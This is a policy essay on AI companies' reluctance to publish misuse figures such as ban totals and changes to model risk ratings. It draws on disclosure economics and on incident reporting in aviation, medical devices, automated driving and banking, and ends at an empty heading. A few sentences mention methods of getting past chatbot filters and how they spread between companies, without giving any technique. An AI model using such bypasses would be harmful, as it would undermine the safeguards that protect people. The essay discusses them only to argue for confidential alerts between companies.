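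These arguments support letting companies use their judgement in choosing a rating and withhold technical details, but they are much less persuasive as reasons for not announcing that a rating has changed. A company that can use its judgement to act early can also use it to put off an inconvenient finding or quietly drop a burdensome rating, and outsiders can only tell which it has done if they know when the change happened. OpenAI already records the removal of a chart from the Astra card. It could record a change of rating in the same log, with the date, the old and new levels and a sentence on the reason, without helping anyone attack a browser.

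## Why companies withhold facts they already have

A company could publish a ban total, or a dated note about a changed rating, without much work. When it doesn't, people may suspect that the fact is embarrassing. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that, under certain conditions, hiding embarrassing facts doesn't work, because people take a company's silence as bad news and every company except the worst therefore chooses to publish. AI companies often stay silent anyway, so some of those conditions probably don't hold for them.

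### Why silence should count as bad news

Imagine five AI companies graded on how well they catch dangerous users, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with one company at each grade. Customers know this, but they don't know which company has which grade. Each company can publish proof of its grade or say nothing, and wants customers to think as well of it as possible.

1. If all five stay silent, customers assume that each has the average grade, 3. The companies with grades 4 and 5 do better by publishing.
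2. Only grades 1, 2 and 3 are now silent, so customers assume a 2. The company with grade 3 publishes.
3. Customers now assume that a silent company has a grade of 1.5, so the company with grade 2 publishes.
4. The company with grade 1 is the only one left. It can stay silent, but customers know its grade anyway.

Economists call this "unravelling". Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students who choose whether to reveal their grades, and proves that it holds for any continuous distribution of quality. If it worked for AI companies, they would publish without a law requiring them to.

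The result depends on several assumptions:

- The company has the fact, and its audience knows that it does. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) list this as one of two main conditions.
- Publishing costs nothing, which is the other condition on the slides.
- The company cannot lie. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* attributes this to strong antifraud laws, and an auditor could have the same effect.
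- Everyone agrees on which facts are good news.
- The audience notices the silence and draws the right conclusion from it.
- The company cares only about what people think of it now.

The last assumption fails in a way that makes companies more open. Smith points out that managers often publish bad news, which is hard to explain with the standard models. Managers may want a reputation for honesty, or fear a lawsuit if the news comes out late. Either motive could have contributed to OpenAI's early warning about Astra. The other assumptions can fail in ways that keep companies silent.

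### When publishing is costly

Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a cost to publishing. Zhu's *Verrecchia (1983)* describes it as a proprietary cost that lowers the value of the business itself, for example when a rival learns something useful.

Suppose that companies' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that publishing costs 15 points. Better companies have more to gain from publishing, so there is a cut-off, T, below which companies stay silent. The silent companies range from 0 to T and have an average quality of T/2, which is what the audience assumes about each of them. A company exactly at the cut-off is worth T − 15 if it publishes and T/2 if it doesn't. It has no reason to prefer either, so the two must be equal:

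T − 15 = T/2, which gives T = 30.

A company of quality 40 publishes because it has 25 points left after the cost of publishing, more than the 15 the audience would assume if it stayed silent. A company of quality 20 would have only 5 left, so it stays silent. In this example, the cut-off for publishing is always twice the cost. If the cost is 2 points, only the worst 4 per cent of companies stay silent, while at 50 points they all do. Small costs therefore can't explain why nearly a whole industry withholds a figure.

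Companies in the model might also prefer that nobody publish, because the audience would then value every company at 50. With a cost of 15, 70 per cent of companies publish, and paying that cost lowers the average to 39.5. Smith notes that each company would gain from a binding promise never to publish, but that society may benefit from disclosure if the cost comes from giving away business information that others can use.

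### When outsiders doubt that the company knows

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tries to explain why managers withhold even facts whose release would not affect future earnings. In the model that grew out of the paper, some companies have nothing to report and can't prove it, so a company with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

Suppose there are 200 companies and only 100 know their own quality. In both groups, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The 100 uninformed companies are all silent and have an average quality of 50. Among the informed ones, the T companies below the cut-off are also silent, with an average of T/2. The average for all silent companies is therefore:

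(100 × 50 + T × T/2) ÷ (100 + T)

Publishing is free here, so a company at the cut-off is worth T if it publishes. It must be worth the same if it stays silent, so the average above must equal T. Multiplying out gives T² + 200T = 10,000, and the positive solution is about 41.4. An informed company of quality 30 can therefore stay silent and be valued at about 41.

The surer the audience is that companies know their own quality, the lower a company's quality must be for it to gain by staying silent. If nine in ten companies knew their quality, the cut-off would fall to about 24.

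Rijo points out that OpenAI has not promised to publish the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically, or the error rate of its system for guessing users' ages, in its Community Safety Report. OpenAI's software ends the chats, so the company can surely count them. It can only estimate the error rate, by checking a sample of users whose real ages it knows, and it may not have a good estimate. A lack of good data could therefore explain why OpenAI would omit the error rate, but not why it would omit the number of ended chats or bans.

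The doubt is greatest for changes to a rating after an AI model's release. Smith suggests that Dye's model fits drug companies well because clinical trials produce important results at times investors can't predict. New evidence about an AI model can also arrive at any time. An outsider who sees no update can't tell whether the company retested the AI model and found nothing, found something and kept quiet, or never looked.

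### When people don't notice the silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of whether people draw the right conclusion from silence. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when receivers guessed high. The setup closely resembles the five companies above, so the theory predicts that senders will reveal every number above 1 and that receivers will treat silence as a 1.

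In the experiment, senders instead revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to guess, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers guessed too high when a sender stayed silent. For example, if receivers guess 2.5 after a silence, senders with a 1 or a 2 gain by hiding it, so the hidden numbers average 1.5, one point below the guess.

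Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when players did not get repeated feedback. Players who keep learning what the silent senders were hiding can become more suspicious. The finding is relevant to AI because people who read about AI companies seldom get that feedback, as the missing figures usually stay unpublished. The Wall Street Journal's reports on banned users are among the few exceptions. However, journalists and regulators have more practice than the players at asking what a company left out.

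A column on the economics site VoxEU about the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a company withholds information. For AI companies, that help could be as simple as a public list of the figures each company publishes and omits.

### When the same fact can look good or bad

A high exam pass rate is clearly good news for a school, but a million bans will make a chatbot company look vigilant to some readers and its product look dangerous to others. In Bond and Zeng's (2018) study of companies that are unsure what their audience wants, silence can be the safest choice. They also cite research by Bederson and colleagues, who found that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not advertise them, while those with somewhat lower ratings did, to stand out from worse ones. Companies with the best results may therefore stay silent, as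 well as those with the worst.

The ambiguity also prevents unravelling from starting. The company with grade 5 has to publish first, and it needs a figure that only a good company could truthfully report. A raw ban total is not such a figure, because a good service and a bad one can have the same total. Even an excellent company might therefore gain little from publishing it. The company would gain more from publishing the share of misuse it catches, but that share is much harder to measure, and outsiders could not easily check it.

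### Reasons that companies give and reasons that others infer

| Reason for withholding | Basis |
|---|---|
| User privacy | Stated: OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law when it asked a court to keep the Tumbler Ridge chat logs sealed |
| Help to attackers | Stated: OpenAI reserves the right to redact published test results for safety |
| Commercial secrecy | Stated: OpenAI reserves the same right to protect intellectual property |
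| Unlike definitions | Partly stated: Anthropic called the EU's reporting templates "not always suitable" for its service |
| Lawsuits | Inferred from the claims against OpenAI |
| Headlines | Inferred from press coverage of bans |
| Rivals' silence | Inferred from the disadvantage of publishing alone |
| Staff cost | Inferred from the work of compiling figures |

The stated reasons for withholding information concern chat logs, test results and official forms, so using them to explain a missing total of banned accounts is an inference. A reason can also explain a company's silence without justifying it. A company may understandably fear embarrassment, but that fear gives the public no reason to accept less information.

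### Reasons to withhold a half-yearly total

Privacy is a weak reason to withhold a total, because nobody can identify a user from the fact that a company banned a million accounts. The risk grows when a company divides the total into small groups. If OpenAI reported one police referral in Iceland in three months, people who knew about a police visit there could guess who the user was. OpenAI could combine small countries or publish a range, as it already does for national security requests.

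An attacker would learn little from the total number of banned accounts, because it doesn't show which words set off a filter or how long a banned user took to come back. Small categories need more care. A report of two bans for biological weapons requests might encourage someone who knew of many more attempts. Combining all dangerous biological and chemical requests into a single figure would reduce that risk.

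Staff cost is also a weak reason to withhold a basic count. Software can add up closed accounts, and OpenAI already compiles other figures twice a year. For the first half of 2026, it reported both the number of its child-safety reports and the number of pieces of content they covered, which was 126,226. More useful statistics would take more work. Staff would have to link each person's accounts to count people instead of accounts, and review a sample of cases again to measure wrongful bans. Cost could justify leaving these statistics out of a first edition, but it is a poor excuse after several years.

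Lawsuits are a more serious concern. The French report *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes* says British Columbia wants OpenAI to pay for rebuilding a demolished secondary school and for mental health services. The eight American states want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Given these claims, a lawyer might well advise OpenAI not to publish how many users its reviewers examined over possible violence but did not refer to the police. A plaintiff could present the figure as a count of ignored warnings, even if nearly all of those users were harmless.

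This reason is much weaker for bans, because a ban total shows the company taking action. Secrecy also gives limited protection in court, where plaintiffs can demand internal records, and British Columbia's case is about a failure to tell the police. If a figure did show negligence, the public would have more reason to see it.

The best reason to hesitate is probably the risk of bad headlines, which differing definitions make worse. A company that counts every warning as an enforcement action will look worse than one that counts only permanent bans, and the difference will rarely appear in the headline. But a company can address most of this problem by publishing its definitions and a denominator with the total. OpenAI already publishes its child-safety figures, which are at least as easy to turn into an alarming headline. The comparison is imperfect because NCMEC receives those reports and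 would know the number even if OpenAI didn't publish it.

Companies may also choose to publish the figures that make them look good. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, according to CNA. That same month, Common Sense Media reported a less flattering finding about late or missing alerts to parents. This fits the laboratory experiment's result, but one pair of findings is thin evidence, and OpenAI may not have measured how late its alerts were.

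Every other disadvantage of publishing is worse when a company's rivals don't publish. If one company publishes and four don't, only that company's name appears in the headlines. The problem would mostly disappear if all five published on the same day with the same definitions, but no company can arrange that alone.

### What Anthropic's figures suggest about the cost

Anthropic is the only company that has published a ban total, so it is the best available test of these reasons. It continued the series in July 2026, even though bans and reversals had both risen sharply. A company that published only flattering numbers might well have stopped then. Anthropic's record shows that a large AI company can compile such a total, keep publishing it and stay in business. It also suggests that Anthropic expected to lose less by publishing than by stopping.

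Anthropic's decision to publish doesn't prove that the cost of publishing is low. In Verrecchia's model, a cost of 40 keeps every company with a quality below 80 from publishing. A company of quality 90 still publishes, because it keeps 50 points after the cost, while the audience would assume a quality of 40 if it stayed silent. Anthropic could likewise be accepting a high cost for a larger benefit, such as a reputation for openness that helps it win cautious customers. Ending a series also attracts more attention than never starting one, so later editions are weaker evidence about the cost than the first.

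OpenAI may also have more to lose by publishing. It probably has far more users, so its total would be larger, and it faces lawsuits over violence. Anthropic doesn't divide its bans by reason, so its experience doesn't show how much harm publishing a breakdown would do to a company. Still, since Anthropic publishes a plain total, a company that considers doing so too damaging should be able to explain how its position differs from Anthropic's.

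### Reasons to withhold details of a case

Privacy is a much stronger reason to withhold facts when they describe one person. Removing the name may not be enough to protect them. OpenAI's October post linked to a news report that gave the Brazilian farmer's age, his home state and his son's age. People who know the family could recognise him from those details. A user whom OpenAI banned but never reported has an even stronger claim to privacy, because no court will examine the evidence.

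Protecting users' privacy does not require a company to keep its own procedures secret. Dupré accepted that there were "very real privacy concerns" about sharing information with the police, but criticised OpenAI for saying so little about how its system for detecting violence works. OpenAI could describe how many reviewers see a case and what they look for without revealing anything about a particular user.

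The other good reason to leave out details is that they can help attackers. An account of exactly how investigators linked a group of accounts would teach the next group what to avoid. But some details also help the public. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes scammers who posed as law firms and as the FBI's internet crime centre and charged a 15 per cent fee before they would "recover" the victim's money. People who have read about the scheme are more likely to recognise it. OpenAI can publish what the criminals did to their victims, but it often shouldn't publish how it caught them.

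OpenAI sometimes publishes details that this reasoning suggests it would withhold. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) names a supposed think tank in Israel that the campaign promoted, and describes the copied academic work on its website and an index that ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. But like OpenAI's earlier case studies, it gives the number of banned accounts only as "a cluster". The people who ran the campaign already knew how many accounts they had lost, because they could no longer log in. Other groups would learn little from a number such as 12 or 60. OpenAI may have been unsure which accounts belonged to the campaign, but it could have given an approximate figure.

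### Reasons to withhold a rating, or only the tests behind it

Publishing full test results can be dangerous, but a rating reveals much less, and OpenAI separated the two when it rated Astra. An attacker might learn from a "High" rating in biology which model to try, but companies advertise their most capable models anyway.

A company could reasonably delay announcing the rating in one situation. Suppose it discovers that a model already in use belongs at High, and the extra safeguards will not be ready for 11 days. Announcing the rating immediately would tell attackers where to look while the model was still poorly protected. The company could add the safeguards first and tell the authorities in the meantime. This would justify a delay of days or perhaps weeks, but only until the safeguards are in place.

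The same argument doesn't work for a lowered rating. A company that lowers a model's rating has concluded that the model is less dangerous than it thought, so it can't also claim that announcing the change would greatly help attackers. If it fears that attackers would rush to use the model once they heard that the filters were weaker, it should probably reconsider the lower rating.

Commercial secrecy is a better argument for withholding the risk ratings of unreleased models. Smith explains that a company has more reason to publish good news that discourages its rivals than good news that encourages them. A Critical rating could do either, because it shows rivals both that the company is ahead and that such a model is possible. OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra before releasing it, so it could evidently bear the commercial risk in that case. The argument is also much weaker after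 release, when rivals can test the model themselves.

That leaves Dye's problem, that outsiders don't know whether a new rating exists. A company could solve much of it by publishing the date it last reviewed each rating, even when nothing had changed, in a single line such as "Reviewed on 1 March, still High". If the next date didn't appear, readers would have a reason to ask why.

A serious drawback of a duty to publish every revision is that it could discourage companies from looking for new information. In Dye's model the share of informed companies is fixed, but a real company can choose how hard to look. If each new finding could lead to a bad headline or a lawsuit, staff might put off retesting a popular model, and the company could truthfully say it knew of no change. Aviation authorities faced a similar problem with pilots, who were the best source of information about their own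 mistakes but had the most to lose by reporting them.

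## Incident reports in aviation, medical devices and automated driving

Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to fine them or suspend their licences. This reporting system grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

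### How a pilot's report becomes an alert

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It decided that people would report more if another organisation handled the reports, so NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, with FAA funding. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and anyone else who notices a hazard can file a report.

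FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the protection for people who file reports with NASA. The FAA does not ask NASA for the reports and may not use them to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still find the pilot at fault, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot filed a report within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent, the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years, and the event must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names included.

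Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. If they see a hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts whoever can fix it. ASRS has no authority to fix the hazard itself or to order anyone else to. NASA sends an Alert Bulletin for urgent matters and a For Your Information notice for less urgent ones. In 2023, one of these notices dealt with confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. An airport representative replied that the markings met the standard but could be hard to make out in bad weather, and that the airport would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge.

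Analysts also combine reports about the same event and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name, as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. The reports that analysts choose for full study go into a public database without names.

In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports. Because so few reports lead to an alert, the system depends on receiving many, and people would probably send far fewer without the protection.

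### Why the reports cannot give an accident rate

Changes in the number of reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) don't reliably show changes in how dangerous flying is. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, without a matching 22-fold rise in danger. Reports also fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many aircraft.

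The people who file reports are not a random sample either. The FAA warns that some people have never heard of the system and that motivation to report differs between groups. Pilots often file to get the waiver, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the American pilots' association AOPA. In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots filed 18 times as many reports as mechanics. Pilots may have made more mistakes, outnumbered mechanics, or wanted the waiver more. NASA does not check whether reports are accurate, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. The FAA therefore advises against using them to measure trends, though it considers them a good way to find hazards.

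A falling count is just as hard to interpret. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) covers a smaller voluntary programme, where reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The review suggests that the season, safer flying and less willingness to report could all have contributed.

Under a separate system, operators must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator. Airliner crashes are also hard to hide, so dividing accidents by flights gives a meaningful rate. But accidents are rare, and investigators often have to reconstruct them from incomplete facts. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* points out that even surviving crew members may be afraid to admit an error. An accident count also leaves out emergencies that crews handle successfully. If an engine fails during take-off and the pilot reacts correctly, there is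 no accident to investigate, although other pilots could learn from the crew's response.

Between 2001 and 2004, NASA contractors surveyed about 29,000 pilots to try to measure how often such incidents happen, instead of waiting for reports. When the Associated Press asked for the results, NASA refused, arguing that they could "materially affect the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of" the airlines, FlightGlobal reported. Members of Congress objected at a hearing in October 2007. The committee's leaders asked why NASA guarded the survey more closely than ASRS reports, which often give the airport and aircraft model, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Air Safety Details Held Up*.

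NASA released more than 16,000 pages of survey data on New Year's Eve, in a form SpaceNews called "hard-to-decipher". A National Research Council review later found the survey too flawed to use for judging air safety. That finding doesn't justify NASA's earlier refusal to release the data, because the agency had defended the refusal on commercial grounds. The episode shows that an agency independent of the regulator can still protect the industry from bad news.

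### An ASRS for AI companies

An AI company's staff would be best placed to use such a system. A reviewer who had cleared a user and later saw that user's name in the news, or an engineer who found that a filter had been off for a week, could report it to a neutral body without going to a regulator. The body could also warn other companies. A trick that gets past one chatbot's filters may well work on a rival's, much as one airline's passengers died on the same approach to Dulles that had nearly killed another's.

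Banned users would not take part, because a user who wanted a poison recipe has no reason to help the company block the next request, whereas a pilot who reports a mistake wants to land safely next time. The waiver would not cover these users either, because it applies only to inadvertent violations.

The public database would also have to change for AI, because attackers can copy a published method of getting round a filter, whereas a report about a confusing taxiway simply helps pilots avoid it. Alerts about such methods would have to go to the companies privately, at least until they had fixed the weakness.

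ASRS removes the names of companies as well as people, according to a talk by NASA (2021). Removing names works less well in an industry with only a few large chatbot makers, where a few details could identify the company. If an AI version also copied the ASRS rule on crimes, a reviewer who reported a mishandled murder plot could lose anonymity, even though outsiders most need to hear about such cases.

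### Surgical staplers and the FDA's second database

Medical device manufacturers report injuries and malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctors and researchers look for problems in its public database, MAUDE. From about 2000, however, the FDA let some manufacturers send many of these reports to an internal database instead, under exemptions in a programme called alternative summary reporting. Kaiser Health News, an American health policy news service, revealed the scale of this in March 2019. The internal database covered about 100 devices, for which only deaths still had to be reported in MAUDE, and had taken in at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016.

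Surgical staplers cut tissue and seal it in one action, so a misfire can cause massive bleeding or infection. Kwazneski, a Florida surgeon, surveyed leading surgeons and found that more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. He did not know that the makers had an exemption. "It seemed like a cover-up," he told reporters in a story reprinted by Shaw Local (2019).

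| Period | Public stapler reports | Non-public stapler reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | fewer than 100 | nearly 10,000 |
| 2011–2018 | about 54,000, by subtraction | more than 56,000 |

The FDA acknowledged the 2016 figures. Becker's Hospital Review's *56K surgical stapler malfunctions were hidden from public* describes the later FDA summary that gives the eight-year figures. The two rows are hard to reconcile, because fewer than 100 public reports a year would total under 800 over eight years, not 54,000. The first row may describe only one company, since a later Kaiser Health News article attributes 84 public reports in 2016 to a single manufacturer, Covidien. Or makers may have filed far more public reports in other years. Either way, about half of the known stapler problems were missing from the database that surgeons relied on.

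Outsiders could have found traces of the programme earlier. A few reports in MAUDE mentioned it, and anyone could request the data under freedom of information law. But a surgeon would have had to suspect that a second database existed before asking for it. The reporters knew both that surgeons had seen staplers fail and that the public figures showed few failures.

An FDA official defended the programme as a way to handle problems that were already well known. That is a fair reason to spare staff from reading thousands of near-identical descriptions, but a poor reason to keep the total from doctors, because a surgeon who knows that staplers sometimes misfire still needs to know how often.

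Staplers had lost their exemption in February 2019, a month before the investigation appeared. Researchers then called for the reports on other devices, and Scott Gottlieb, the FDA's commissioner, replied that he had no immediate plans to release them. The agency soon announced that it would end the programme and publish the data, Lupkin and Jewett reported, and by 1 July it had put records of 5.7 million incidents online. Blood glucose meters accounted for more of them than any other device, according to Lupkin (2019). The records soon played a part in at least one patient's lawsuit, and AI companies have reason to fear similar consequences.

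The FDA's treatment of deaths would work well for AI misuse. A company could report each case in which someone was hurt and publish only totals for routine cases. The stapler case also suggests that telling a regulator is not enough when other people make decisions based on the public record. A partial record can mislead them more than no record, because a low number may reassure them. OpenAI's case studies carry less of this risk, since a dozen chosen cases are clearly not a complete list.

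A similar gap in AI companies' figures would be much harder to discover. Someone in the operating theatre witnesses every stapler failure, so Kwazneski could check the official figures against his colleagues' experience. When a chatbot gives someone a poison recipe, the user and the company may be the only witnesses. People who misuse chatbots also learn from published reports, which isn't a concern with stapler failures. And many bans, unlike malfunction reports, concern harm that somebody only asked about.

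### Crash reports for automated cars

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report certain crashes. Its Standing General Order covers automated driving systems, which aim to do all the driving under set conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver keeps watching the road. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

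Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, the five-day limit also applies if a vehicle needed towing, and the company must report most lesser crashes monthly. The five days start when the company learns of the crash, even if its only source is an unverified customer complaint, lawsuit or news story. Fines for a late, incomplete or false report can reach $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

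The companies get much less protection than pilots do. NHTSA can use the reports to open investigations and seek recalls, and it publishes them with the company's name. A company can ask NHTSA to keep only three items confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the crash narrative. NHTSA withholds these items while its chief counsel considers the request, so a company can keep the narrative from the public for some time even if its request is weak.

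For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems to redact every crash narrative, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. When it lifted the redactions, the narratives suggested that the automated system was not to blame for most of the crashes, so the redactions had hidden much that was in Tesla's favour. The narratives also included embarrassing details that a count of crashes would not show. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes at least two cases in which a remote human operator appears to have been driving, including one in which the operator drove the car up a kerb and into a metal fence.

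*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla still redacts the narratives in nearly all its driver-assistance reports. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none, which weakens any claim that a carmaker needs such secrecy to compete. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas were stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped.

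### Crashes without mileage

The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive, so outsiders have to estimate both. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) divides 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin, Texas, by an estimated 800,000 miles, which gives one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla's benchmark for human drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, about a quarter as often.

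The mileage estimate could be wrong, but the robotaxis would have had to cover about 3.2 million miles, four times the estimate, to match the human figure. A more serious problem is that the two counts may not cover the same events. The order includes low-speed scrapes that a private driver might never report. If the benchmark leaves those out, the robotaxis' record looks worse than it is.

Comparing companies is even riskier. NHTSA's page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a carmaker whose vehicles transmit data immediately after a crash may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. AI companies' counts of child sexual abuse reports have the same weakness.

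The amendments make trends hard to follow as well. NHTSA revised the order in 2021, 2023 and 2025, and the last revision added a property-damage threshold of $1,000 for some minor crashes. Its chief counsel wanted companies to "spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). A drop in reported minor crashes after June 2025 could come from the new threshold. NHTSA also stopped requiring a monthly report from companies with nothing new to report, so a month without a report can now mean either that a company had no crashes or that it failed to file.

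Companies may file incident reports late. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it had found numerous reports of crashes that happened several months or more before Tesla reported them. The agency opened an audit, which it could do because the reports let it compare crash dates with filing dates.

Researchers can use the data to find particular kinds of crash, see which companies withhold their narratives, and choose cases for closer study. The counts alone are not enough to rank companies by safety or calculate a crash rate.

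For AI misuse, the most useful features to copy would be the fixed deadlines, the company names and the rule that even an unverified complaint requires a report. The three-item limit on secrecy would need to change, because AI companies' narratives could help attackers, which is a better reason for redaction than Tesla had. Someone would have to check the redactions quickly, or companies could use that reason to hide their mistakes.

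### What would count as a misuse incident

A car crash is a physical event, and other drivers, the police or an insurer may also know about it. A ban is a decision that the company makes about someone whom its own software has found. If the law required a report for every ban, a company could reduce its reports by banning fewer people. A better trigger would be something that happens outside the company, or that it cannot easily redefine. The three systems suggest different treatment for different cases:

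- **Someone was hurt.** A company that learns that an attacker had used its chatbot to prepare would have to file an individual report within days, as carmakers do for a fatal crash. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would have triggered such a report in February 2026.
- **The chatbot gave dangerous help, but nobody is known to have been hurt.** This is the closest equivalent to a near miss in aviation. A neutral body could receive the details in confidence and warn other companies.
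- **The chatbot refused.** Companies could report these attempts as totals, much as device makers did, but in public.

Companies would then count attempted harm separately from actual harm. The categories would not show what the user intended, but companies could also record whether the user had mentioned a victim or a plan.

AI companies would also need a common way to avoid counting the same case twice. ASRS analysts merge reports about one event into a single record, and NHTSA gives reports of the same crash a shared identifier. If a gang of scammers used both ChatGPT and Claude, OpenAI and Anthropic could each report the same people. Matching those reports would require the companies to share information about users with each other or with a third party, which would reduce users' privacy somewhat.

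Cases where a chatbot gave dangerous help would be the hardest to check. The company would have to notice the bad answer, judge it dangerous and report its own failure. A penalty for late reports would not help if the company never looked for such answers, and a penalty for every bad answer would discourage it from looking. Protection like the pilots' waiver would suit these cases best, as long as it covered honest mistakes by the company and its staff but not a decision to leave a known weakness unfixed.

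## Confidential safety ratings in banking and nuclear power

Every insured bank in the United States has a safety rating that it is not allowed to disclose. Nuclear power plants get a similar confidential rating from an institute that their owners set up. An AI company could cite both industries as precedents for keeping a model's rating private, but banks and plants do not assign their own ratings.

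### How examiners rate a bank

Regulators call the bank rating CAMELS, after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank has the cash to meet withdrawals) and sensitivity to market risk, such as a rise in interest rates. Examiners grade each component from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). They also give an overall grade, using their judgement rather than averaging the six. Clozel explains in *Bank wins right to sue regulator over Camels rating* that an overall 4 makes an institution a "problem bank".

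A bank is told its ratings but may not disclose them. The OCC (2019), which supervises national banks, treats examination reports as its own property. With very limited exceptions, a bank needs written permission to disclose any part of them. Unauthorised disclosure can lead to a fine or prison, according to regreport.info's *OCC* (2019). The ban applies even to business partners. In 2005 some insurers were asking for a bank's ratings before they would cover its directors against lawsuits. The FDIC, which insures deposits, and other regulators reminded banks that the law forbade sharing them.

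### Runs, candour and the objections to secrecy

The main argument for secrecy is that publishing a bad rating could cause a run. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million. It has $15 million in cash and $90 million in loans, but the loans would fetch only $70 million if it had to sell them this week. If most depositors stay, the bank can pay everyone in time. If they all want their money at once, it can raise only $85 million, and the last to withdraw lose money. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw should therefore try to withdraw first. A published rating of 4 could start such a run, even at a bank that might otherwise have survived.

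The other argument for confidentiality is that it encourages candour. Examiners can demand a bank's loan files, but they also depend on managers to admit doubts that the files don't record. Managers who expect the examiners' conclusions to be published have a reason to say as little as possible.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Deposit insurance has a limit, so customers with larger balances risk their money without knowing what the regulator thinks of the bank. Because depositors never see the grade, they can't tell whether it is too generous or challenge it if it is. A bank can challenge a grade it considers too harsh. Vedder Price's *Can a Bank Go to Court to Challenge its CAMELS Rating?* describes a 2017 appeal ruling that revived a lawsuit by Builders Bank, a small bank with an overall grade of 4.

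Analysts try to estimate the ratings from public accounts. American Banker's *Bank Exam Ratings May Not Be as Secret as You Think* reports that they can't reproduce the official grades exactly, partly because the quality of management is hard to measure. A bank's management grade has leaked at least once. The Wall Street Journal reported that examiners had lowered Wells Fargo's to 3 in 2017, which led to headlines and speculation about new penalties, according to JD Supra. It did not lead to a run, but Wells Fargo was one of the country's largest banks and a 3 is a middling grade, so the leak is weak evidence of how a published 5 would affect a small bank.

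### What regulators publish about weak banks

The FDIC publishes the number of problem banks every quarter without naming them. There were 47 in the second quarter of 2026, the fewest since the third quarter of 2023, according to S&P Global (2026). That was about 1.1 per cent of the 4,238 insured institutions that reported to the FDIC for that quarter (FDIC, 2026). Unlike AI companies' ban totals, the FDIC's counts have a denominator and a fixed threshold.

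Withholding names would work poorly for AI ratings. A reader can't guess which 47 of more than 4,000 banks are in trouble, but there are only a few large AI companies, so leaving out their names would hide little, as with NASA's reports.

In 2009, during the financial crisis, regulators went further and published results for named banks. They estimated how much the 19 largest bank groups would lose in a deep recession, and announced in May that ten of them together needed about $75 billion more capital. Depositors did not rush to withdraw their money from those ten. Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2010 that investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Shares did worse at banks with larger shortfalls than investors had expected. In a later study, Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna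 Kovner found unusually large price movements and heavy trading when the Federal Reserve published further stress test results, so investors were still learning from them.

These findings weaken the claim that naming a weak bank will cause a run. But investors who saw the 2009 results also knew that the government had promised capital to any of the banks that could not raise it privately, and a bank with a bad CAMELS grade has no such promise.

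### What Silicon Valley Bank's secret ratings showed

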